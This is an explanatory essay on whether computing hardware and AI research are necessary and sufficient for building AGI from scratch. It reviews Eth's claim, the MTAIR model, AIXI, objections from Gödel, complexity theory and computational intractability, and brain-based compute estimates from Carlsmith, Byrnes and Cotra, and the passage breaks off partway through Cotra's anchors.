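# Are computing hardware and AI research necessary and sufficient for building AGI from scratch?

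## The claim and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as humans in most or all kinds of thinking. Some proposals for building it start from the human brain, either borrowing its working principles or copying one particular brain into a computer. Others start from scratch, with programmers either devising the algorithms themselves or setting up a machine-learning process to find them, without using a brain as the pattern. AGI built this way is called de novo AGI. What it takes to build it matters to engineers deciding how to spend money. It also matters to anyone who wants to forecast AGI or control its arrival, because people can measure a necessary input and perhaps restrict it.

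In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Daniel Eth (2017) wrote that AI research and computing hardware, "taken together and at an advanced enough level, seem necessary and sufficient" to produce de novo AGI. Eth, then in the applied physics department at Yale University, was mainly asking which kind of AGI would be safest if it came first. He made this claim as a step towards answering that question and did not defend it separately.

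### Three paths and what each requires

Eth distinguishes three paths to AGI. On the de novo path, programmers devise algorithms that produce intelligence, which researchers often picture as an extension of existing machine learning. On the neuromorphic path, they study the human brain and copy certain key features of its architecture. In whole brain emulation, they scan one particular person's brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer, which should then think much as that person does.

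The de novo path directly requires hardware and AI research. The neuromorphic path requires hardware and neuroscience, with enough conceptual understanding of the brain to turn its methods into algorithms. Emulation also requires neuroscience and hardware, probably more hardware because the computer has to reproduce so much detail. Eth adds nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record what happens inside the cells of a living brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had argued that automated electron microscopes, together with laboratory experiments on neurons, could supply the necessary detail instead, but Eth doubts it.

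Hardware is the only item that all three paths share. On Eth's account, then, AGI in general does not require AI research, because neuroscience could in principle take its place. AI research becomes necessary when AGI must be built "de novo", which excludes using the brain as the source of the design. Eth admits that the boundaries between the paths are not sharp. For instance, a simulation of a generic human brain falls somewhere between the neuromorphic path and emulation. Artificial neural networks take their name and a little of their structure from biology, but they count as de novo where their workings come from training and experiment rather than the study of a brain.

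Earlier writers had divided the requirements differently. Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a "hardware argument" that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and James Martin had put forward in several variants. In this argument, processors with the power of a human brain become cheap by 2040 or so and human-level AI follows within thirty years, so hardware is very nearly sufficient by itself, given time. Ray Kurzweil, in *One Half an Argument*, an essay for the website Edge, called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and looked to the human brain for the missing methods, though he did not think the brain was the only route. Nick Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, listed hardware, software and input/output mechanisms, and dismissed the last as trivial because cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed. Eth goes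 further than Kurzweil in one respect, by claiming that his list is complete.

### Why the claim is almost true by definition

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never comes about without it, and sufficient if the result always comes about with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of a locked front door, which nobody can open in the normal, non-violent way without the key. If the door has two locks with different keys, each key is necessary but not sufficient, and the two together are sufficient provided that nobody has also bolted the door from the inside. Eth claims that computing hardware and AI research are like the two keys, each necessary for building AGI from scratch and together sufficient.

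The strength of the claim depends on Eth's definitions. He uses "AI research" to mean software research that actually brings de novo AGI closer, whatever its purpose. He says that much current work in the field does not do this, and that very little of it explicitly aims at AGI. He also does not specify what level of hardware or AI research would be "advanced enough".

These definitions imply that both inputs are necessary. A program needs a machine to run on. If the program does not come from a brain, somebody has to find it or set up a search that finds it, and either is AI research.

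The claim of sufficiency is nearly as hard to refute as the claim of necessity. If a laboratory with enormous computers and the best methods of its day tried to build AGI and failed, a defender could reply that the research was not yet advanced enough, and could say the same after every failure. If the laboratory failed because it lacked suitable training data, which many people regard as a third input, the defender could count collecting data as research too.

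This always works because of the claim's logical form. Strictly read, the claim is that there is some level of hardware, H*, and some level of research, R*, such that a society that has reached both has all it needs. Failed searches cannot refute a statement of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist", which is not refuted by failing to see a unicorn in one place, because there could be one elsewhere. Similarly, seventy years of AI research without AGI would be evidence about the levels already tried, but not about higher ones.

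The claim still has some content, because the strict reading rests on one substantial assumption, that a computer program can have general intelligence. If no program could, however fast the machine, then no levels would be high enough, and Eth would be wrong. Popper thought untestable claims could still have value. He held that a theory can start out untestable and become scientific once people work out how to derive specific predictions from it, as astronomers eventually did with Copernicus's sun-centred system.

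### A reading that evidence can test

Testing Eth's claim requires deciding which circumstances to hold constant. The philosopher John Mackie called the circumstances that an inquiry holds constant its "causal field", and nothing in that field can count as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the example of a person's death. Nobody dies without having been born, but an inquiry that takes for granted that the person was born and lived for a while will not count the birth as a cause.

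For de novo AGI, the natural field is today's world with its ordinary resources, including working power grids, chip factories, investors, an internet full of text, and the cameras and microphones that Bostrom thought trivial. Against that background, we need to find out whether de novo AGI requires another distinct kind of input that hardware and research would not bring with them, and whether an abundance of either hardware or research could make up for a shortage or absence of the other.

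Evidence could count against Eth's claim in two ways. If AGI depends on some resource that computing power and ingenuity can't replace and money can't readily buy, the two inputs are not sufficient. If somebody reached AGI with a crude search on a gigantic computer, research would be necessary only in the sense that somebody had to write the search. Eth takes this second possibility seriously, but as a danger rather than an objection. He writes that with enough hardware, it may be possible to "brute-force" an AGI without understanding it well, or to create one with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, keep those that score best and vary them again.

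The two-key picture fits such cases badly because it assumes that more of one input can't make up for a lack of the other. If hardware and research can substitute for each other, many combinations of the two could be enough, some heavy on computing and some heavy on insight, rather than one pair of thresholds. The useful question is then how much of one it takes to replace a given amount of the other.

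The choice of what to treat as background is partly a matter of convention, and it can determine whether hardware and research seem sufficient. Data hardly counts as an input if the text of the internet is treated as background, but otherwise it is a third requirement. Neither choice is wrong, but two people who choose differently may think they disagree about AI when they disagree about what to take for granted.

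### The 2021 model: hardware and software, by any method

In 2021 Eth and colleagues made the idea more precise as part of a project to map disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarizes the project. Their target was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, alone or together, do almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do, or quickly learn to do it. This is close to AGI but uses an economic test instead of a psychological one.

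The team listed six methods and a catch-all for methods not yet thought of. Evolutionary algorithms, deep learning with ordinary improvements, and hybrids of statistical and symbolic AI all belong on Eth's earlier de novo path. An approach that draws heavily on cognitive science sits near its edge. Brain emulation or simulation and neuromorphic AGI complete the six. In general a method succeeds on the first date when both its hardware and its software are available, and machine intelligence arrives with whichever method succeeds first. If Hᵢ is the date on which method i has enough hardware and Sᵢ the date on which it has the software, the arrival date T is

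T = minᵢ max(Hᵢ, Sᵢ)

A method needs both its hardware and its software, so it succeeds at the later of the two dates. Any one method is enough for AGI, so T is the earliest date on which a method succeeds. To use invented figures, suppose deep learning has its hardware in year 5 and its software in year 12, while emulation has its hardware in year 10 and its software in year 40. Deep learning would succeed in year 12 and emulation in year 40, so T is year 12. Faster chips would not bring T forward in this example unless they also sped up software development.

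Mackie's account of causes has the same structure. A house may burn down because a short circuit occurs where there is oxygen and no sprinkler system, or because an arsonist uses petrol where there is oxygen. Hardware is like the oxygen in this example because it is part of many combinations, whereas any particular kind of software is part of only one.

The structure can bias forecasts in two opposite directions. Someone who estimates a date for every method, with independent errors, and then picks the earliest will tend to pick a method whose estimate is too early. Within each method, the bias is toward a late date, because the requirement that seems likely to be met last may well be one whose estimated date is too late. The team noted both biases but corrected for neither because they could not tell which was larger.

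The model differs from the simple 2017 pairing of hardware and research in two ways. First, the amount of hardware that deep learning needs is no longer fixed. The team started from what current methods would require and adjusted the figure for expected progress in algorithms, so better research lowers the hardware threshold. Second, some methods now have their own conditions. Deep learning needs enough data of the right kind, evolutionary algorithms need a suitable environment or dataset, and emulation has to overcome legal and social resistance. Eth's own later work therefore gives some support to people who think two inputs are too few, at least where the background does not already supply the rest.

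The model handles feedback poorly because its diagram contains no loops. Eth had given feedback some weight in 2017. Better hardware lets researchers test algorithms faster and use computation-heavy design methods such as genetic algorithms. Better AI can find superior chip designs, and computers already help engineers design the next generation of computers. Nanotechnology supplies new materials for chips, and both hardware and AI help advance nanotechnology. The 2021 team could represent part of this feedback with one optional assumption, that hardware progress is the main driver of algorithmic progress. A user of the model who accepts it projects algorithmic progress from the growth of computing power instead of from the passage of time. Hardware and research would then still be two inputs, but research would largely be a product of hardware.

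### Compute and its three uses

"Compute" is the amount of calculation that hardware supplies. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures speed. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a reference chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so one chip running at its peak for a day would perform nearly 10²⁰ operations. Real workloads run well below peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in the cost estimates of *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the main stage of training achieves roughly 15 to 35 percent of it.

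AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into creating a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference compute goes into running the finished model each time somebody gives it a question or task. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, often in small trial runs, before a company commits to a large run.

The final training run is the best-known expense, but it is a small part of what companies spend on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu put its share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, over one-year periods ending in 2025. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data generation, and models that the companies never released. The sample is small and the error bars are wide. The figures also measure spending,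 and experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the gap in operations performed is probably narrower than the gap in money. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D took the larger share in 2024.

Eth's word "hardware" covers all three uses, which can require very different amounts of it, so whether there is "enough" depends on the use. A computer fast enough to run an AGI may be far too slow to create one. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) compares the speed of supercomputers with the processing power of the brain, which bears most directly on running a mind, whereas the 2021 team's main hardware estimates concern training.

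Experiment compute is hard to classify because it belongs to both of Eth's inputs. A laboratory that buys more chips for its researchers increases its hardware, and if the experiments go well, it also advances its research. An economist measuring how far one input can replace the other has to decide whether to count those chips as hardware or research, and the result may depend on that choice.

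## Whether any computer program could have general intelligence

Eth's claim requires that a computer program can be generally intelligent. The usual argument for this is that the human brain is a physical system and computers can simulate physical systems. Some critics deny that the brain or mind is a physical system that a computer can simulate. Others accept that such a program is possible but argue that machine learning could not find one in any reasonable time.

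### Simulating a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out a careful version of the argument. He was asking whether intelligent machines would go on to design still more intelligent ones, and he first needed a reason to expect machines at least as intelligent as an average human. One of his arguments has three premises:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will be able to emulate this machine.
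- If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. Every organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to except the brain. He supports the premise about emulation by arguing that simulations can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that a close enough simulation of those processes would emulate any machine made of them. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists a physical limit, the Bekenstein bound, on the information that a finite space with finite energy can contain. This limit also suggests that a brain could be emulated, because a finite description should be enough for its state.

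The simulation does not have to be perfect. Chalmers requires only that it reproduce approximate patterns of behavior, which is much easier than predicting what a particular person will say on a given day. Brains are noisy, and people remain intelligent when they are tired or distracted, so a simulation whose errors were about as large as the effects of these disturbances would be intelligent too.

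The last premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behavior. John Searle argued that a program could manipulate symbols without understanding them. His argument is about understanding rather than performance, so it does not count against AGI defined by what a system can do.

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining way to resist the argument is to deny that the brain is wholly mechanical. Someone could argue that a nonphysical mind influences the brain in ways that nothing artificial could reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical but finds little evidence for this stronger view, though he does not think the matter is entirely settled.

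A brain emulation would not be AGI built from scratch, but it would be an ordinary computer program. If a generally intelligent emulation is possible, being a program does not rule out general intelligence, however the program was made.

### AIXI, the limiting case of unlimited compute

Marcus Hutter approached the question from the opposite end, by asking what the best possible agent would do if calculation cost nothing. His answer, AIXI, does not imitate a brain at all. It interacts with an unknown environment in cycles, each time taking an action and then receiving an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a one-line formula for the action it takes in cycle k:

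aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. Curly brackets show what each operation ranges over. Each q is a program that might describe how the environment works, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The final sum includes only programs for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. When U runs q on the agent's actions, the output must be exactly the observations and rewards in question, including those the agent has already received. AIXI learns by excluding programs that fail to reproduce its past observations and rewards.

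Each surviving program has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), which halves with every extra bit, so simpler explanations count more. The other Σ signs use these weights to average over what might happen, and each max picks the action with the highest average total reward, rₖ + … + rₘ. The Σ and max signs alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. The "arg" before the first max means the formula returns the best action rather than its expected reward.

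Suppose that one cycle remains and only two programs fit what AIXI has observed so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 80 and 20 percent. Under the shorter program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right gives nothing. Under the longer one, the left gives nothing and the right gives 3. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses the left.

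No computer can carry out the full calculation, because it involves infinitely many programs q, some of which run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones do. Hutter described AIXI with a finite lifetime as "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, though nobody would know when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI as originally defined for an unlimited future is not even limit-computable. Two actions may be exactly equal in value, which is hard to establish, and the original definition of value also assumes that the agent survives forever. They obtained a limit-computable version by changing that definition and accepting choices that are only very nearly the best.

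In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) constructed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each one t steps of calculation per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward to come. AIXItl uses only the programs that it has proved never overestimate, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, by a measure of intelligence he defined for the purpose, AIXItl beats every other agent within the same limits of time and length.

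Its computation time per cycle is on the order of t · 2^l, because there are about 2^l programs to run. If l is 100 bits, about the length of twelve typed characters, and each program takes a single operation, one cycle would need about 10³⁰ operations. An H100 chip running at its peak would take about 40 million years to do them. A useful agent would probably need a program longer than twelve characters, and each additional bit doubles the time.

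Hutter points out that unlimited compute alone does not make AI trivial. Perfect chess becomes easy, since a computer can search every line of play, but driving a car does not, because somebody must first define the problem precisely. Hutter proposes AIXI as a statement of the AI problem. If that statement is right, a builder with unlimited compute has little design work left beyond choosing the rewards, the reference computer U and the length of the agent's life. This supports Eth's suspicion that enough hardware could make up for a lack of understanding.

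We can learn very little from AIXI about computers that people can build. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, write that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of compute to make steady gains in intelligence. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine. Much narrower approximations do work. Hutter describes one that learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

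AIXItl also cannot replace the argument from brain simulation. Hutter showed that it outperforms the other programs within its limits, but this would not show that it is intelligent if all of those programs were stupid. We can conclude that AIXItl would reach human level for some t and l only if we already know that some program does.

### Gödel's theorem and noncomputable physics

The oldest mathematical objection comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed how to construct a true arithmetical statement that can't be proved from a given set of axioms and rules, provided the set is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and checkable by a machine. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human can nevertheless see that the statement is true. Since a theorem-proving program amounts to such a set of rules, Lucas concluded that no program can equal a human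 mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the person knows the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Without that knowledge, the person can show only that Gödel's statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine following those rules can prove this too. Nobody has shown how people could know that the rules describing their own reasoning are consistent, and people do contradict themselves. Hutter says the fallacy is to assume that human or machine minds are infallible at deduction. Logic plays no basic part in AIXI, which treats everything it learns about the world as uncertain. The theorem also does not prevent programs from doing original mathematics, because it shows only that a fixed set of rules can never prove some statements, without limiting how much else the rules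 can prove.

Penrose also proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes. Artificial intelligence would then still be possible, but not through a computer program alone, unless "hardware" is stretched to include a new sort of physical device. Genewein and colleagues call it a widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate every physical process with finite resources. They mention Penrose as a dissenter.

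Even if Penrose is right about the brain, a program could in principle respond to the world as a person does. A person lives for a limited time and exchanges signals of limited precision with the world, so a finite table could list every possible history of incoming signals and the person's response to each. Any finite table can be written as a program, whatever physics produced its entries. Leike and Hutter use the same reasoning when they note that, for a fixed lifetime, AIXI's best course of action fits into a finite number of bits and is therefore computable.

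Such a table would be enormous. If a person received just one bit per second for an hour, there would be 2³⁶⁰⁰ possible histories, a number with more than a thousand digits. The brain needs far less storage, and so would a simulation of how it works. Noncomputable physics therefore would not rule out every program with general intelligence, but it might rule out the compact ones, which are the only ones anyone could build or run.

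### Complex systems and open-ended possibilities

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), accept that the mind is physical but argue that AGI is still out of reach. They hold that AGI would require a working mathematical model of the human mind, and that the mind and body together form a complex system whose elements and interactions change over time, whose behavior depends on context, and which never settles into equilibrium. They conclude that nobody can write adequate equations for such a system, and that machine learning cannot extract a model from past data because the system's past behavior is not representative of its future behavior.

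This is a serious reason to doubt that anyone could predict a particular mind, but an AGI does not have to do that. We can't use a weather simulation to predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year, yet it can produce storms and fronts that behave like real ones. Similarly, a program could have a person's range of abilities without predicting what any particular person does. Patterns of thought can also change while the laws governing molecules stay fixed, and Chalmers's premise about simulation depends on the laws at that level. Changing environments do not rule out learning in principle either, since Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI's guarantees cover computable environments whose statistics change over time. There is still a practical worry about whether researchers can find the right program when they cannot write the equations and the data are a poor guide.

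In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman see affordances as an obstacle to general intelligence in computer programs. Affordances are the opportunities for action that an object offers to a creature with goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or prop a door, and nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce them from a description of the tool. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that organisms can discover and exploit new uses but an algorithm never can, because it works within a space of possibilities that its programmers have defined.

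A program's possibilities must be fixed at some level, but the uses of objects need not be. A robot may have a fixed set of motor commands without a fixed list of things it can do with a screwdriver, just as the 26 letters of the English alphabet don't limit what people can write about. AIXI is an extreme case, because its hypotheses include every program rather than a catalogue of objects and their purposes.

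Kauffman and his colleagues could answer that novelty in living things does not follow from any underlying laws, so even a perfect simulation of an organism and its surroundings would miss it. They and Chalmers would then disagree about whether physical law determines what organisms do, apart from chance. Most of the evidence from biology and physics favors Chalmers on this point. Kauffman and his colleagues also hold that only a self-maintaining organism has goals of its own, which is more relevant to whether an AGI would need a body than to whether a program could match human performance.

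### The proof that learning human behavior is intractable

A different objection applies even if a suitable program exists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that human thinking is computation, then try to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in a feasible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

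Pr(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The situation s is drawn at random and described in at most n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and Bₛ is the set of behaviors a person might show in situation s. The vertical bars count the members of a set. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing, so if 5 behaviors out of 100 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time. The program only has to beat the guessing rate by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

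The proof that this modest task is intractable starts from an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some efficient program of limited size gets every label right or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows explosively with n.

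Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues feed it the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors. They run it several times, test each program it produces on fresh examples and keep the best. If that program clearly beats chance, the perfect program must exist; otherwise, the perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. The method would therefore quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI resembling a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that the systems companies build in the meantime are "decoys".

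Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the step that gives the puzzle to the learner. The puzzle's examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behavior, so it may not work on the puzzle. The proof holds if the method has to work on every such distribution, but then it concerns learning in general rather than learning to behave like a human. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't be learned efficiently.

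Human behavior is highly structured. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and the images people see have regular patterns. Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong when a proof ignores this structure by replacing "AGI" with the recognition of images in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labeled photographs. The same mathematics then implies that learning the task is intractable, although a neural network learned it in 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Practical learning systems have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favor some patterns over others, and these can make a structured problem easy even when the general problem is intractable.

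Van Rooij and colleagues stress that human thinking is open-ended and that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. This could help defend their argument, because human behavior might then include examples as hard as those in the puzzle. Guerzhoy considers this defense and finds it incomplete. For instance, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but an AGI does not need to. A successful defense would have to identify behavior that is both unlearnable and essential to human-level intelligence.

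Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, because no property of human behavior appears in the theorem. He does not claim that learning human-like behavior is tractable, and nobody has proved that it is. Even a corrected theorem would not completely rule out AGI. Such results describe how difficulty grows with n, not how hard the task is at the sizes that matter to people. And an AGI has to match human abilities, which it might acquire through trial and error instead of by copying people.

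In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds a dilemma for anyone who thinks that no physical process could tractably produce human-level language. Since creatures with such language did arise on Earth, either an exponentially unlikely event occurred or P ≠ NP is false. P ≠ NP is the unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, and most intractability results assume it. The dilemma addresses a broader claim than the disputed proof does. Evolution did not learn from samples of human behavior, so a critic could accept everything that evolution achieved and still doubt Dr. Ingenia's method.

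### Programs that exist and programs that research can find

Guerzhoy sorts objections to language models partly by whether they deny that a computer could do a task at all, do it in a feasible time, or learn it from a feasible amount of data. He finds that surprisingly many are about learning, including several that at first seem more fundamental. Objections to AGI follow much the same pattern. The arguments that no suitable program could exist are weak, and the better points in Landgrebe and Smith and in van Rooij and colleagues concern how anyone would obtain one.

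Every case of a problem can have a program that solves it, even if no general method can find those programs. For any fixed lifetime, some program contains AIXI's best policy. But Leike and Hutter proved that, for at least some choices of the reference computer, no algorithm can take an arbitrary lifetime and return the best policy, or even one guaranteed to be close to the best.

Human-level intelligence is a much lower target than AIXI, and many different programs may reach it. Searching for one blindly would still take far too long, as the amount of computation AIXItl needs shows. Chalmers judged in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software, not hardware, because "we have to find the right algorithms" and nobody had come close. AI research has to shorten the search enough for computers that people can build.

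## How much computing is needed, from one human lifetime to the whole of evolution

The less builders know about how to design a mind, the more computing they need to build one. Someone who had a finished AGI program would need only a machine to run it. Someone who could program a learner as good as a human baby would also need enough computing to train it. Someone who knew only how to vary programs at random and keep the better ones might have to repeat much of what evolution did. Estimates for these cases range from one gaming computer to a calculation that would take all the world's AI chips longer than the universe has existed.

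### Running a finished AGI

Estimates of the computing needed to run an AGI are usually based on the human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any task a brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the number.

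The method Carlsmith trusts most starts from synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals called spikes. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each event's effect, the whole brain needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A second method takes artificial systems that do the work of the retina or the visual cortex and scales them up to the size of the brain. A third uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's energy supply limits how much computing it can do. The fourth, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, is based on how much information the brain's parts can send one another.

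Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that the science is far from settled. These are estimates of how much would be enough, and a program that works differently from a brain might need much less.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) gave a 75 percent probability that one gaming PC of that year could run an AGI at human speed. By AGI he meant a program that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He assumed researchers would have about three years to make the program efficient after the method became widely known. The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, about a twelfth of Carlsmith's central figure.

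Part of the reduction comes from choosing the lower end of Carlsmith's ranges. The rest comes from the idea that someone who understands what neurons accomplish could skip the details of how they do it. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes gives the real example of the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly took a PC roughly a thousand times as fast, while rougher imitations ran the same games on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes guesses that skipping the details of neurons saves a factor of about 100, but he says he has no argument for that number.

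Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books or more. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of its own memory, which is enough for the first estimate but not the second, though Byrnes kept his estimate of 75 percent. He also reports an objection from Jacob Cannell, who thinks that compressing a brain's memory so far would greatly increase the calculation needed to use it. A machine that instead stored one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 terabytes.

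A current AI chip easily meets the speed requirement. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 at 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, nine times Carlsmith's central estimate, with 180 gigabytes of memory. That speed is for very coarse 4-bit numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so the B200 would reach a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with more exact 16-bit numbers. One B200 could hold Byrnes's 100 gigabytes, but holding 100 terabytes would take more than 550 of them.

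Companies own far more chips than that. Even the 10²¹ FLOP per second that Carlsmith thinks is probably more than enough equals the peak speed of a million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest designers had sold about 20 million AI chips before the end of 2025. If "advanced" hardware in Eth's claim meant a computer that calculates as fast as a brain, it has probably existed since at least 2020, when Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but nobody had a program that would make Fugaku intelligent. "Advanced" is therefore a real condition only if it refers to the hardware needed to find such a program. That amount can't be given as a single number, because it depends on how the builders search.

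### From one lifetime to all of evolution

In machine learning, creating a program takes far more computing than running it once. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. The ratio seems much smaller for brains. Byrnes points out that bringing up a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky had put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million, and Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. If the human ratio applied to an AGI running on Byrnes's gaming PC, training it would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 at peak speed would finish in 20 months.

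The best-known attempt to estimate training compute is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. A model is transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the definition is based on impact rather than human-level thinking. Cotra looked for biological quantities that might be close to the answer and called them anchors.

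The smallest is one human lifetime. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach its most productive age, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

The largest is the activity of every animal brain since neurons first appeared, about 600 million years or 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, which gives

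10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Adding up the energy that animal brains have consumed leads to a similar ceiling, of about 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, partly because machines learn from much more experience than people do. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Evolution may also have given babies useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She then reduced the probability that less than 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough, reasoning that if it were, some company would already have paid for such a profitable run.

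Between the two ends she placed three anchors that combine the brain's speed with the way neural networks learn. Each multiplies three quantities:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. H, the "effective horizon", is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change improved the model. N is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's rate, and assumed about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

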